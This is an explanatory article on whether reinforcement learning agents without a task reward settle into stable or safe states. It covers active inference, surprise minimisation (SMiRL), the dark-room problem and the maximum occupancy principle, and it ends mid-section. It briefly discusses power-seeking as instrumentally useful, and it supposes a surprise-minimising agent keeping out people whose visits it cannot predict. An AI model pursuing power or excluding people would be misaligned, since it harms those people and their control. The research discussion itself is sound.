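# Do agents without a reward settle into safe or stable states?

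## What it means for an agent to have no reward, and to be stable or safe

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the environment fixes the rest of the problem, but the designer has to craft the reward. If the designer supplies none, does the agent settle into a harmless state?

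Researchers disagree, partly because they study different agents. Most of these agents act on an intrinsic objective, a quantity computed from their own actions, states or predictions, and different quantities produce opposite behaviour. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main theories and, for several of them, describes the absurd behaviour that would result if the theory were taken to its limit. For example, an agent built only to keep its condition close to a set point would shut itself permanently in a dark room stocked with food and water, while one built only for variety would never leave a roulette table that offered enough bets.

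The question is hard to answer as worded because "no reward" describes several situations with different consequences, and an agent can be safe or stable without being both.

### A decision process without a reward

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a rewardless version as a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

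*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) makes this concrete with an agent on a five-by-five grid. At each step the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Food appears in two opposite corners. In the basic version, a corner with food empties with probability 0.2 at each step, and an empty one refills with the same probability. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and the agent can store at most 30. The agent can tell whether a corner has food only by standing on it, so its state consists of its position, its energy and its belief about each corner.

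At zero energy, the agent can only stay where it is, forever. This is an absorbing state, one the agent cannot leave once it has entered, and it is the usual model of death or shutdown. Turner and colleagues call a state "terminal" if every action leads back to it, and distinguish it from a state where the agent can remain because at least one action leads back. A robot that keeps selecting "stay" at its charger and a robot with a flat battery in the hallway have both settled, and logs of their positions would look much the same, but only the first robot can still leave.

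Objectives that run over an indefinite future also need a rule for adding up what happens at each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of an outcome once for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, one unit per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and only about an eighth of that comes after the twentieth step. With γ = 0.99, the total is 100, and about four fifths comes after the twentieth step. Starving in twenty steps therefore matters little to an agent with γ = 0.9 and a great deal to one with γ = 0.99, whatever its objective counts.

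### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice or event is, and is calculated as −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. An agent that picks among four moves with equal probability has an action entropy of 2 bits, and one that always goes left has 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) State entropy is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen its action. Entropy can also describe where an agent has spent its time over a whole run. Some papers call this "state entropy" too, so it can be called "visit entropy" to avoid confusion.

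Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that it equals the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains when the other is known. If a panel has four buttons, pressed equally often, and each opens its own room, knowing the button removes all 2 bits of uncertainty about the room, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If a lottery with equal odds picks the room regardless of the button, knowing the button leaves all 2 bits of uncertainty in place, so the mutual information is 0.

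Entropy and mutual information also differ in how far ahead they let an agent look. Moreno-Bote and colleagues stress that the entropy of a long stretch of behaviour is the sum of the expected entropies of its parts. The value of a state can then be written in terms of the values of the states that follow, a recursion known as a Bellman equation, which a computer can solve for an unlimited future. Mutual information between actions and states does not add up in this way, so the designer has to fix how many steps the agent looks ahead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote stopped at five, which with five actions already means 3,125 action sequences from every state; ten steps would mean almost ten million. The two food corners lie eight moves apart, so an agent that looks five steps ahead cannot take both into account. Part of any difference between it and a far-sighted agent comes from that limit.

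### What "no reward" can mean

Taken literally, having "no reward" means having a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy then collects the same total reward, so every policy is optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls any reward function with this property "trivial". A reward of 5 in every state, including those where the agent is dead, is also trivial. Watching an agent can't establish that its reward is zero, because an agent with zero reward may do anything, including exactly what an agent with a real goal would do. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that any method guaranteed to recognise a zero reward must misread some agents that have a real goal.

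The behavior of a program with zero reward depends on details outside the objective, such as whether it breaks ties at random or takes the first action on its list. Neither rule ensures rest or safety. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, ran a walker that chose uniformly at random among its available moves in a world of four rooms, each with a food source. It died before it could visit much of the map. Under a zero reward, that walker is optimal, and so is one that stays on the food.

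Research on reward-free behaviour mostly concerns agents with an intrinsic objective, whose behaviour can be predicted. Moreno-Bote and colleagues define an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of state and action, whereas an intrinsic reward also depends on the agent's own policy. In their simplest example, the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability with which the agent chose its action. A move that the agent makes one time in four gives a reward of 2 bits, but if the same move becomes a habit, made nine times in ten, the reward falls to 0.15 bits. A fixed function of state and action could not change in this way. Yet once the objective, the environment and γ are given, the best policy follows as strictly as it would from a task reward.

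These agents arguably do have a reward. Yu and colleagues classify intrinsic motivation as one kind of reward mechanism, which engineers often combine with the task reward in a weighted sum. The term "reward-free" is defensible only in the narrower sense that nobody has specified a task. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to meet their own expectations, fits even that sense poorly, because the designer specifies a distribution of preferred outcomes. Kiefer, who is sympathetic to the theory, grants that in computational models this distribution works much like an ad hoc reward. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote kept the distribution as simple as they could, with equal preference for every state except zero energy, but the aversion to zero energy still came from the designer.

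An agent may also have a goal that the observer does not know. Knowing only that the agent has some goal is no more useful for predicting its behavior than knowing that its reward is zero, because *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any rewardless decision process, every policy is optimal under some reward function. To make a forecast, the observer has to weight the possible goals and average over them. Turner and colleagues do this with a probability distribution over reward functions, and ask how likely a given action is to be optimal. Suppose a corridor leads left to one room and right to two, the agent can stay in any of them forever, and the three rooms' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A very patient agent heads for the best room, which is on the right with probability 2/3. If the observer instead gives all the weight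 to goals that reward only the left room, that probability falls to zero.

Two cautions apply to such forecasts. Turner and colleagues' main definitions use reward functions that assign a fixed number to each state, so they do not cover objectives that depend on the agent's policy. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent reach its goals from what the agent will actually pursue. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank because robbery would violate his other values.

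The phrase "reward-free reinforcement learning" also names an unrelated engineering problem. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores first and is given reward functions afterwards, for which it must compute good policies without collecting more data. During exploration, the algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for reaching each state in turn and learns policies that get there. It then gathers data with a random mixture of those policies. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, rather than linearly as it does when the reward is known in advance. The paper is about how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for any reward function, so its results don't apply to the behavior of an agent that never receives one.

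### Stable, low-risk and safe for others

From here on, we call an agent stable if it mostly visits a few states, and low-risk if it is unlikely to die. We call it safe for others if it does not harm people or other agents or deprive them of control.

Simulations on the five-by-five board show that two agents can run about the same risk yet differ widely in how settled they are, so one property does not guarantee the other. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared an active inference agent with an agent on the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), which in their simulations maximised the variety of its future actions. The active inference agent has a precision setting that controls how strictly it follows its best option. As they raised this setting from 0.5 to 10, the agent lived longer and longer, and its visit entropy fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, roughly the difference between using fifteen cells evenly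 and using two. Among the active inference agents, then, greater stability went with lower risk. But at a setting of 0.8, where the active inference and MOP agents had comparable lifespans and similar action entropy, the MOP agent crossed between the food corners 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. Moreno-Bote is one of the originators of MOP, and a single small board cannot show how common this pattern is.

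Stability without low risk is even easier to produce. A starved agent stays in one cell forever, so a stability measure that keeps counting after death gives the best possible score to a policy that kills the agent.

An agent's visits and lifespan are not enough to determine whether it is safe for others. A delivery robot that spends its idle hours at a charger in front of a fire exit is stable and runs almost no risk, but it could block people trying to escape a fire. In a decision process with a single agent, other beings appear only as part of the state or of the way states change. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues include a pet in one of their simulations, and its location is part of the agent's state. The pet's welfare affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent's objective depends on it.

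### The competing views and the survival reward

One view is that reward-free agents settle. An agent that minimises surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability its model gave to what it then observed) should end up where it can predict what comes next. A rival view, represented by MOP, is that agents keep moving, and that they avoid death because a dead agent can no longer vary its actions. A third view is that they gather control over their surroundings, either because they maximise empowerment (the most information their actions can transmit to their later states) or because control would help with most of the goals they might turn out to have.

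These views now share a good deal of mathematics. Moreno-Bote and colleagues write the main intrinsic objectives as variants, some of them approximate, of one discounted sum of future action entropy plus a weight times future state entropy. The four-button example shows the effect of the weight. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, action entropy is 2 bits in either version, while state entropy is 0 bits when the buttons work and 2 bits when the lottery decides. With a weight of +1, the working panel scores 2 and the lottery 4, so the agent should choose the lottery, as MOP with state entropy implies. With a weight of −1, the scores are 2 and 0, so the agent should choose the panel it can control. The free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, requires a large positive weight and an extra term for preferred states. Not everyone accepts MOP as the general case from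 which the rest derive. Kiefer also treats the theories as one family, but reads MOP as containing a hidden constraint of the kind that is explicit in active inference.

To find out what an intrinsic objective adds, one needs to compare it with an agent that cares only about staying alive. Such an agent receives a survival reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 after death. Its discounted return over a life of N steps is (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 it collects about 63 in a life of 100 steps and 100 in an endless one. By the review's criterion this reward is extrinsic, since it depends on the state alone. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use the survival agent as the comparison in several experiments. In a game of cat and mouse, for instance, they mixed random actions into its policy and tuned their frequency until it lived as long on average as the MOP agent. Any remaining difference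 in behaviour cannot come from a difference in lifespan. This comparison requires that the agent can die. If no absorbing state is reachable, the survival reward is 1 everywhere and every policy is optimal again.

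## The view that agents settle into predictable states

Living things must stay within a narrow range of conditions to survive. A person is in danger if their body temperature moves more than a few degrees from normal, even though the air outside may vary by forty degrees over a year. Staying within range takes work, such as eating, sweating and finding shelter, because order decays when nothing maintains it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston built the free energy principle on this observation. According to *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, the principle holds that biological systems resist disorder by acting on their surroundings to minimise surprise.

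Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to an observation, so an observation given a probability of 1/1,000 carries about 10 bits of surprise. When the model is accurate, average surprise over time equals the entropy of the observations. An agent that keeps this average low for long must therefore see much the same things repeatedly, which makes it stable almost by definition. This definition does not specify where the agent settles or whether it can survive there.

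An agent can rarely calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to add up every hidden cause that could have produced what it sees. Friston's theory therefore substitutes a quantity that the agent can calculate, called free energy. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives the formula:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise at observation o. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's beliefs q about the hidden state s are from the beliefs it should hold after seeing o. D is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The agent can lower free energy by correcting its beliefs, which reduces D, or by acting so that it observes something more probable.

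### Expected free energy

An agent that plans ahead has to score observations it has not made yet. In active inference it does so with expected free energy. Kiefer writes this quantity, for each future step of a plan, as the sum of two terms:

G = D[Q(o) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(o|s)]

Q(o) is the distribution of observations the agent expects if it follows the plan, and P(o) is the distribution it prefers. The distance between them is the "risk" of the plan, which is not the same as the chance of dying. Suppose an agent prefers to find its room warm nine times in ten and cold one time in ten. A plan that leaves the room warm half the time has a risk of 0.74 bits. A plan that guarantees warmth still has a risk of 0.15 bits, because the agent is trying to match a distribution in which the room is sometimes cold. An agent rewarded for warmth would choose the plan that guarantees it.

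The second term is ambiguity, which is how uncertain the observation would remain even if the agent knew the true state. A thermometer that reads high or low at random, whatever the temperature, has an ambiguity of 1 bit. A working thermometer has none, and neither does one jammed at 20 degrees. Kiefer also rearranges the whole quantity into the expected surprise under the agent's preferences minus the expected information gain, which is how much the observation should change the agent's beliefs. This form distinguishes the working thermometer from the jammed one, because only the working one offers any information gain.

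It is doubtful that active inference is reward-free, because the designer usually supplies the preferences, P(o). Kiefer, however, points to a formulation in which the preferences are the agent's predictive model, averaged over the actions it might take. "Preferred" then means "usual for an agent like this one", and nobody has to write a separate list of good outcomes. An animal could get this model from evolution and upbringing. A machine either gets it from the designer or learns it from experience, and the designer avoids specifying which states the machine should settle into only if the machine learns it.

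### An agent that learns what is familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent of the second kind. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. They contrast it with active inference methods that encode the task reward as a prior, meaning a set of expectations the agent holds before it has any data. In its basic form their agent starts each episode, a single run of a game or simulation, with a blank record and treats as familiar whatever it has seen since the episode began. It works as follows:

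1. The agent looks at the current state, the parameters of its density model (an estimate of how probable each state is) and the number of steps so far, and chooses an action.
2. The environment moves to a new state s, and the agent receives the reward log p(s), where p(s) is the probability the model gave to s beforehand.
3. The agent adds s to the record and refits the model.
4. After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

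Berseth and colleagues used simple density models. For the block-stacking game Tetris, the model held one probability for each cell of the board, equal to the share of frames so far in which a block had filled that cell. If a block has filled a cell in one frame out of ten, the cell adds −0.15 bits to the reward when it is empty in the next frame and −3.32 bits when it is filled. The reward is the sum over all cells, so it is higher for boards that look like earlier ones. For states made of continuous measurements, such as joint angles, they fitted a bell curve to each measurement.

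The agent needs to see the model's parameters because the same board can earn a low reward early in an episode and a high one later, once the record contains many similar boards. If the agent sees the parameters, the reward depends only on things it can observe, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process and standard algorithms apply. The agent can also plan for changes in its own model. An unfamiliar place may be worth entering if the agent can stay there, since the place becomes more familiar with each step. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that stands outdoors in changing weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through states it has never seen, but once it is inside, what it sees hardly changes.

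The expected surprise, summed over an episode, is an upper bound on the entropy of the states the policy visits, and equals that entropy if the model is accurate. Training the agent to maximize log p(s) therefore pushes it to concentrate its visits on fewer states, which is how stability is defined here.

### Games and simulated robots

Berseth and colleagues tested the agent in environments that become disordered unless it acts, and they measured this tendency. They compared it with agents trained by two methods that reward novelty. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards an agent for events that its model predicts badly, and random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for states unlike those it has trained on. They also trained an "oracle" agent on the real task reward.

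In Tetris, on a board four cells wide and ten high, the surprise minimiser reached near-perfect play after 3,000 epochs of training. It never let the pile reach the top, matching an oracle trained to avoid that. Its reward did not include completing rows, but pieces keep falling, so clearing rows is the only way to keep the board looking as it did before. Agents trained with ICM and RND built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell as training went on.

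VizDoom is a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. Berseth and colleagues used two scenarios in which enemies throw fireballs at the agent, and measured failure by how many hit it. Explosions greatly change the image on the screen, so the surprise minimiser learned to dodge the fireballs. The novelty seekers again got worse with training.

The remaining tests used a simulated two-legged figure in surroundings that tended to knock it over. In the first, it started by sliding towards a cliff at a metre per second, and it learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. In the second, on a treadmill moving backwards at the same speed, it learned to jump forward to stay on longer. In the third, it learned to stay on a narrow pedestal despite random pushes and a barrage of boxes. Surprise minimisation reduced falls in all three. Because there are many more ways to fall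 than to stand, the novelty-seeking agents threw themselves off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled about on the treadmill.

These are strong results for an agent that nobody told to stay upright or clear rows, but they depend on several choices by the experimenters. The agent tended to end games early to return to a familiar opening position, so Berseth and colleagues made it invulnerable during VizDoom training. In Tetris, they continued the episode with a fresh board after a failure and kept adding to the same record. The agent that avoided deaths in Tetris therefore could not start a new episode by losing. When they also fixed the length of the robot episodes, the agent still fell less on the cliff and the pedestal, but it had trouble learning on the treadmill.

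The experimenters also decided what could surprise the agent. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of state representation strongly influences behaviour, and suggest that designers could use it to specify tasks. For example, a household robot whose density model covers only its own joint angles could stand still in a burning kitchen and record almost no surprise. If the model also covered the camera image, the flames would affect how much surprise it recorded. The designer's choice would therefore produce two very different robots, even though neither has a task reward.

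### Accepting surprise now to have less later

Agents that minimise surprise can seek out unfamiliar states to reach more predictable ones, which makes them harder to predict than if they simply avoided anything unfamiliar. In an experiment called *HauntedHouse*, the agent starts on the left of a map with enemies chasing it. A safe room on the right, which the enemies cannot enter, lies behind doors whose positions change in every episode. Searching for the doors exposes the agent to unfamiliar views, while the safe room is highly predictable. The trained agent searched for the doors, and its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower later on.

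An example with invented numbers shows how the discount factor can determine whether a surprise minimiser hides in the nearest corner or crosses the house to reach a better one. Suppose the search adds 5 bits of surprise per step for 40 steps, and the safe room then removes 1 bit per step for the next 460. Without discounting, the search adds 200 bits and the room removes 460, so the agent should go. With a discount factor of 0.9, the search adds about 49 bits and the room removes about 0.15, so the agent should stay where it is.

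However, the agent found the safe room only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting locations it had rarely been to. With surprise minimisation alone, it explored too little to reach the room. On the treadmill, too, it developed a good walking gait only with a novelty bonus. Berseth and colleagues regard novelty seeking and surprise minimisation as complementary, because novelty seekers measure surprise against everything they have ever experienced, while their own agent measures it within one episode. These results support the claim that leaving a bad spot can be the best policy under the objective. But an agent that learns by trial and error may settle in the bad spot anyway, because it never discovers the alternative.

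Too much weight on predictability can also hold back an agent that has a task. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) added the SMiRL reward to a simulated controller that sets energy prices for office workers. With a weight of 0.12 on surprise, the controller reached its best task reward in roughly half as many steps as without the SMiRL reward. At 0.25 or more, it settled on a worse policy than it did without the SMiRL reward, possibly because it explored too little. Even at 0.12, the controller made consumption steady from day to day by concentrating it in large peaks just before the expensive hours, which Arnold and colleagues acknowledge would be bad for the grid at scale.

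### The dark room

The best-known objection to the free energy principle is that it seems to imply that an agent should enter a dark, silent, empty room and never leave. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The objection assumes that an agent acts only to minimise its surprise over time, and that it can get to such a room and stay there. Because almost nothing happens in the room, the agent would soon be able to predict everything it observed, and nothing else in its makeup would give it a reason to leave.

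People plainly do not settle into predictable states and stay there, so the conclusion that surprise minimisers would do so is a problem for surprise minimisation as a theory of the human mind. For an artificial agent, the same conclusion is only a prediction, and a welcome one for anyone who hopes that agents without a reward will stay put. The replies to this objection matter here because each one, if it works, is also a reason to expect the agent to leave its predictable state.

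Hunger would drive the agent out of the dark room only if the agent had a standing expectation of being fed. The objective penalises surprise, and starvation carries little surprise for an agent that sees it coming, even though it is bad for the agent. Sun and Firestone make this point in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quoting the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that anyone lying in the dark can predict how hunger will develop: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

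Friston's reply supplies such an expectation. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, H[S], from their entropy given a model, H[S|m]. The model includes prior beliefs, some innate, such as an aversion to dehydration. If a person's model gives a day in the dark a probability of one in a thousand, each such day carries about 10 bits of surprise, however uneventful. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark. So a bat could be content in a room that a human would want to leave, although both are minimising surprise.

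This answer makes the theory consistent, but Sun and Firestone think it may leave the theory unable to explain anything. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's defence of his view that reinforcement shapes all behaviour. When the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to people who talk to themselves or play music alone, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this kind of explanation fits any behaviour. Sun and Firestone worry that "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will" has the same defect. Some defenders of the theory present this flexibility as a virtue. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), any scheme that optimises an objective can count as minimising surprise if one writes the optimal values in as the agent's preferences. So to predict where a surprise-minimising agent will go, we need to know what it expects.

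### Whether the replies bring in a preference

Defenders answer that an agent's expectations are not arbitrary. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), argue that a working agent must make optimistic predictions. It may go on predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and because its body keeps failing to confirm the prediction, it looks for food. The conditions an organism needs to survive determine its first expectations. Once a theorist has specified the organism and its habitat, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

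But an agent that predicts it will eat can remove a mismatch with reality either by eating or by dropping the prediction, which may be easier. One could make some predictions impossible to revise, yet people on hunger strike do seem to revise theirs. Van de Cruys and colleagues explain this through precision, the confidence that the agent attaches to each prediction. The agent acts to fulfil a confident prediction but gives up a weak one when the evidence goes against it. In a hunger striker, political or social expectations temporarily carry more precision than signals from the stomach. One can build this mechanism into a machine, but a person or a training process must still set the initial precisions, which play much the same role as the strengths of desires.

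Sun and Firestone press this point in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by adding a nutrient drip and a thermostat to the room. This "Homeostatic Room" meets every bodily expectation, so an agent with only those expectations should stay, though a person probably would not. If defenders of the theory add expectations about friends and mountain hikes, the agent will leave, but only because they have listed what it wants. Which expectations count as optimistic depends on what the agent desires, and the theory was supposed to do without desires.

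Their other example concerns pessimism. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If people act to make their predictions come true, this expectation should make the person drink more. Engineers usually design active inference agents to store what the agent expects to happen, Q(o), separately from what it prefers, P(o). Such an agent can predict that it will drink too much and choose a different plan because the prediction is far from its preference. This solves the problem, but it gives the agent something very like desires, separate from its beliefs. The problem returns in the formulation that uses a single model for both, because an agent that usually drinks too much will also prefer to drink too much.

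*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends the broader theory but also rejects this use of "optimism". An agent whose model makes dark rooms its normal home would count as just as optimistic when it looked for one, which would be an odd use of the word. Whether an agent seeks dark rooms depends on whether its model specifies them as characteristic of the agent.

Another reply tries to explain why the agent would leave the room without specifying where it should go. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues appeal to expected free energy and its information gain. An agent that wants few surprises over the long run should learn how the world works, even if learning is surprising at first. On this account, curiosity follows from the mathematics and doesn't have to be added separately.

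Suppose an agent can stay in a dark room, where it always observes "dark", or go next door and read a dial that points to A or B with equal probability. It chooses the option with the lower expected free energy. If it prefers all three observations equally, both rooms carry 1.58 bits of expected surprise under its preferences. Reading the dial also provides 1 bit of information, so the expected free energy is 0.58 bits next door and 1.58 in the dark room, and the agent goes to look. If the dial never moves, the agent has nothing more to learn after reading it. Both rooms then score 1.58, and the agent has no reason to choose one over the other. If its preferences are instead 80 per cent for "dark" and 10 per cent each for A and B, the dark room scores 0.32 and the unread dial 2.32, so the agent never goes to look.

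Information gain therefore gives an agent a reason to leave the dark room if it is still uncertain about something and does not strongly prefer the dark. It does not explain why the agent would stay out once the world is familiar. Sun and Firestone similarly object that people replay favourite songs and go on adventures when terminally ill, though doing so is unlikely to improve their predictions. They also object that Seth and colleagues never say how long the "long run" is, so almost any result could fit. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry. They hold that the free energy principle is a framework for generating testable models and cannot itself be tested.

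Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, doubts that prediction error could serve as motivation, even if minimising it would favour the right actions. When a lion approaches, an agent needs an answer at once, but a system that passes on only its errors may have to guess and check several times before it finds one. Klein is criticising a theory of how brains work. His criticism would not apply to a machine with separate preferences and a fast planner, but surprise minimisation was meant to make separate preferences unnecessary.

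SMiRL can test this diagnosis because its density model can start empty or with data the designer chose. When Berseth and colleagues filled the initial record with images of a checkerboard pattern on a Tetris board, the agent tried to reproduce the pattern. In another test, they gave a simulated walker eight recordings of walking as prior data, alongside a task reward, and the walker learned faster and fell less. In both tests, the expectations supplied beforehand acted as goals, with no change to the algorithm.

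An agent that starts with an empty record has no expectations about dark rooms, so the defence that they would surprise it does not apply. Berseth and colleagues accept that their agent may trivially find low-entropy behaviour in a static environment, which is the dark-room prediction. Such an agent has no reason to leave the Homeostatic Room once it has found it, but it might have a reason to keep out anyone whose visits it could not predict.

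## The view that agents keep moving

Newborn babies move their limbs without meaning to, and infants start to babble within their first year. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues take such restlessness as their starting point. Most theories of behaviour treat movement as a way to get food, money or some other reward. Under the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), an agent instead aims to keep varying its actions and the states it visits, and it eats because it would otherwise have to stop. Kiefer describes this as intrinsic motivation carried to its logical conclusion. On this view, an agent has reason to leave a comfortable dark room whenever there is more to do outside.

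### How MOP scores behaviour

An MOP agent scores more for a step if it was unlikely to choose that action, and more again if the action was unlikely to lead to the state that followed. The total score of a path through states s and actions a is its return:

R = −Σ γ^t ln[π(a_t|s_t)^α · p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)^β]

Here π is the agent's policy, p is the probability of the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The weights α and β set how much the agent cares about varied actions and varied outcomes. The value of a state is the average return over all the paths that could follow from it:

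V(s) = E[Σ γ^t (α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t))]

H(A|s) is action entropy and H(S′|s, a) is state entropy. Only the ratio of β to α affects behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0 in most of their experiments, so only action entropy counted. If the outcome of every action is certain, state entropy is always zero and β makes no difference.

The Bellman equation for this value is:

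V(s) = α H(A|s) + Σ_a π(a|s) [β H(S′|s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)]

The policy that maximises this value has a simple form:

π*(a|s) = exp{[β H(S′|s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V*(s′)] / α} / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials for all available actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. The best achievable value, V*(s), equals α ln Z(s). This kind of rule, called a softmax, makes better actions more probable but never gives an available action a probability of zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only one set of values solves these equations. A computer can find it by starting every value at zero and recalculating until the values stop changing.

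Suppose an agent with α = 1 and β = 0 faces two doors. The first opens onto a hall where it will always have nine moves to choose from, and the second kills it. The hall is worth ln 9/(1 − γ) and death is worth 0, so the odds of the agent choosing the hall are 9^(γ/(1 − γ)) to 1. With γ = 0.5 the odds are 9 to 1, and the agent walks through the deadly door one time in ten. With γ = 0.9 they are about 387 million to 1. If both doors open onto equally good halls, the agent picks each half the time, whatever γ is. The agent therefore acts randomly when the choice matters little and almost deterministically when a mistake would cut off a long future.

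### Why entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only reasonable measure of how much of the space of possible paths an agent occupies. Their proof starts from four conditions. The gain from a step must depend only on the step's probability p, fall as p rises, and have a slope that changes without jumps. The occupancy of a two-step path must also equal the sum of the occupancies of its steps. Only −k ln p, with k positive, meets all four, and its average is entropy.

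The last condition, that a path's gain must equal the sum of its steps' gains, does the most to narrow the choice of measure. Suppose an agent twice chooses among four equally likely moves, so that each two-step path has a probability of 1/16. Measured by −log₂ p, each step gains 2 bits and the path gains 4, which is the sum of the two steps. The simpler measure 1 − p also falls smoothly as p rises, but it gives 3/4 for each step and 15/16 for the path, when the sum is 3/2.

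The theorem shows how to measure occupancy but doesn't justify maximising it. It also treats an action and its outcome as a pair, which corresponds to equal weights α and β. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues introduce unequal weights as a generalisation. Setting β to 0 changes nothing in a deterministic environment, but one of their main experiments includes a cat that moves partly at random, so the theorem doesn't single out the objective they used there.

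### Experiments against a survival agent

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an MOP agent with one rewarded for surviving. In most comparisons, they made the survival agent act randomly often enough that the two agents had the same average lifespan.

The first environment is the world of four rooms in which the random walker died early. Each room measures five cells by five and has food in the corner farthest from its doors. An agent can step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, or stay where it is. Each step uses one unit of energy, and the agent can store up to 100 units. Over 50,000 steps, the MOP agent used all four rooms, and it visited every cell unless meals were small. The survival agent spent most of its time at one food source, even though 45 per cent of its steps were random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also gave the survival agent a tiny bonus for reaching food, to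 break ties between equally safe policies, which may partly explain why it stayed near the food.

The cat-and-mouse game gives clearer evidence. The agent is a mouse with a home that the cat cannot enter, but the only food is outside, in an arena with an obstacle in the middle. In the main version, a full store of energy lasts 15 steps. The cat tends to move towards the mouse and kills it on contact. The MOP mouse often lured the cat into chasing it around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. The survival agent used the same trick, but up to 90 per cent of its rotations were clockwise.

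The survival agent took random actions on 6 per cent of its steps in this game, but these were spread evenly across all situations, and isolated random steps rarely add up to a complete trip around the obstacle in the other direction. The MOP mouse varied its behaviour most where both routes were about equally good. The two agents did behave differently at the same average lifespan, but the survival agent used a crude form of randomness. One that randomised more when its options were nearly equal might also have used both routes.

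In the third environment, the agent balances a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It dies if the cart reaches the end of its track or the pole leans more than 36 degrees, three times the usual limit. The survival agent held the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from the states where it would die. The MOP agent constantly swung the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues liken to dancing. The survival agent took no random actions in the main comparison, but its behavior still varied little when they added enough random actions to make the two agents' lifespans match.

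These three problems are small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy almost directly. To test MOP on a harder problem, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot that dies if its body drops too low or rises too high. They trained it with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that normally combines action entropy with a task reward, and set the reward to zero. The robot learned to stand and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. The survival agent, which again had a matched lifespan, stayed much closer to its starting point and hardly moved for long periods.

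Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then gave the robot a limited store of energy and placed food at a distance. The MOP robot walked straight to the food, ate, and then began to wander. It typically reached the food sooner than the survival agents did, though its paths varied more. The researchers excluded one of the five survival agents from this comparison because it often failed to reach the food, which if anything biases the comparison in favor of the survival agents.

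A follow-up, *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, adds movable objects to navigation problems. The agents approached the objects to play with them or to use them as tools to reach more of the space. So an MOP agent may rearrange its surroundings as well as move through them, if rearranging them gives it more to do.

### Almost deterministic when hungry, "somewhat risky" when fed

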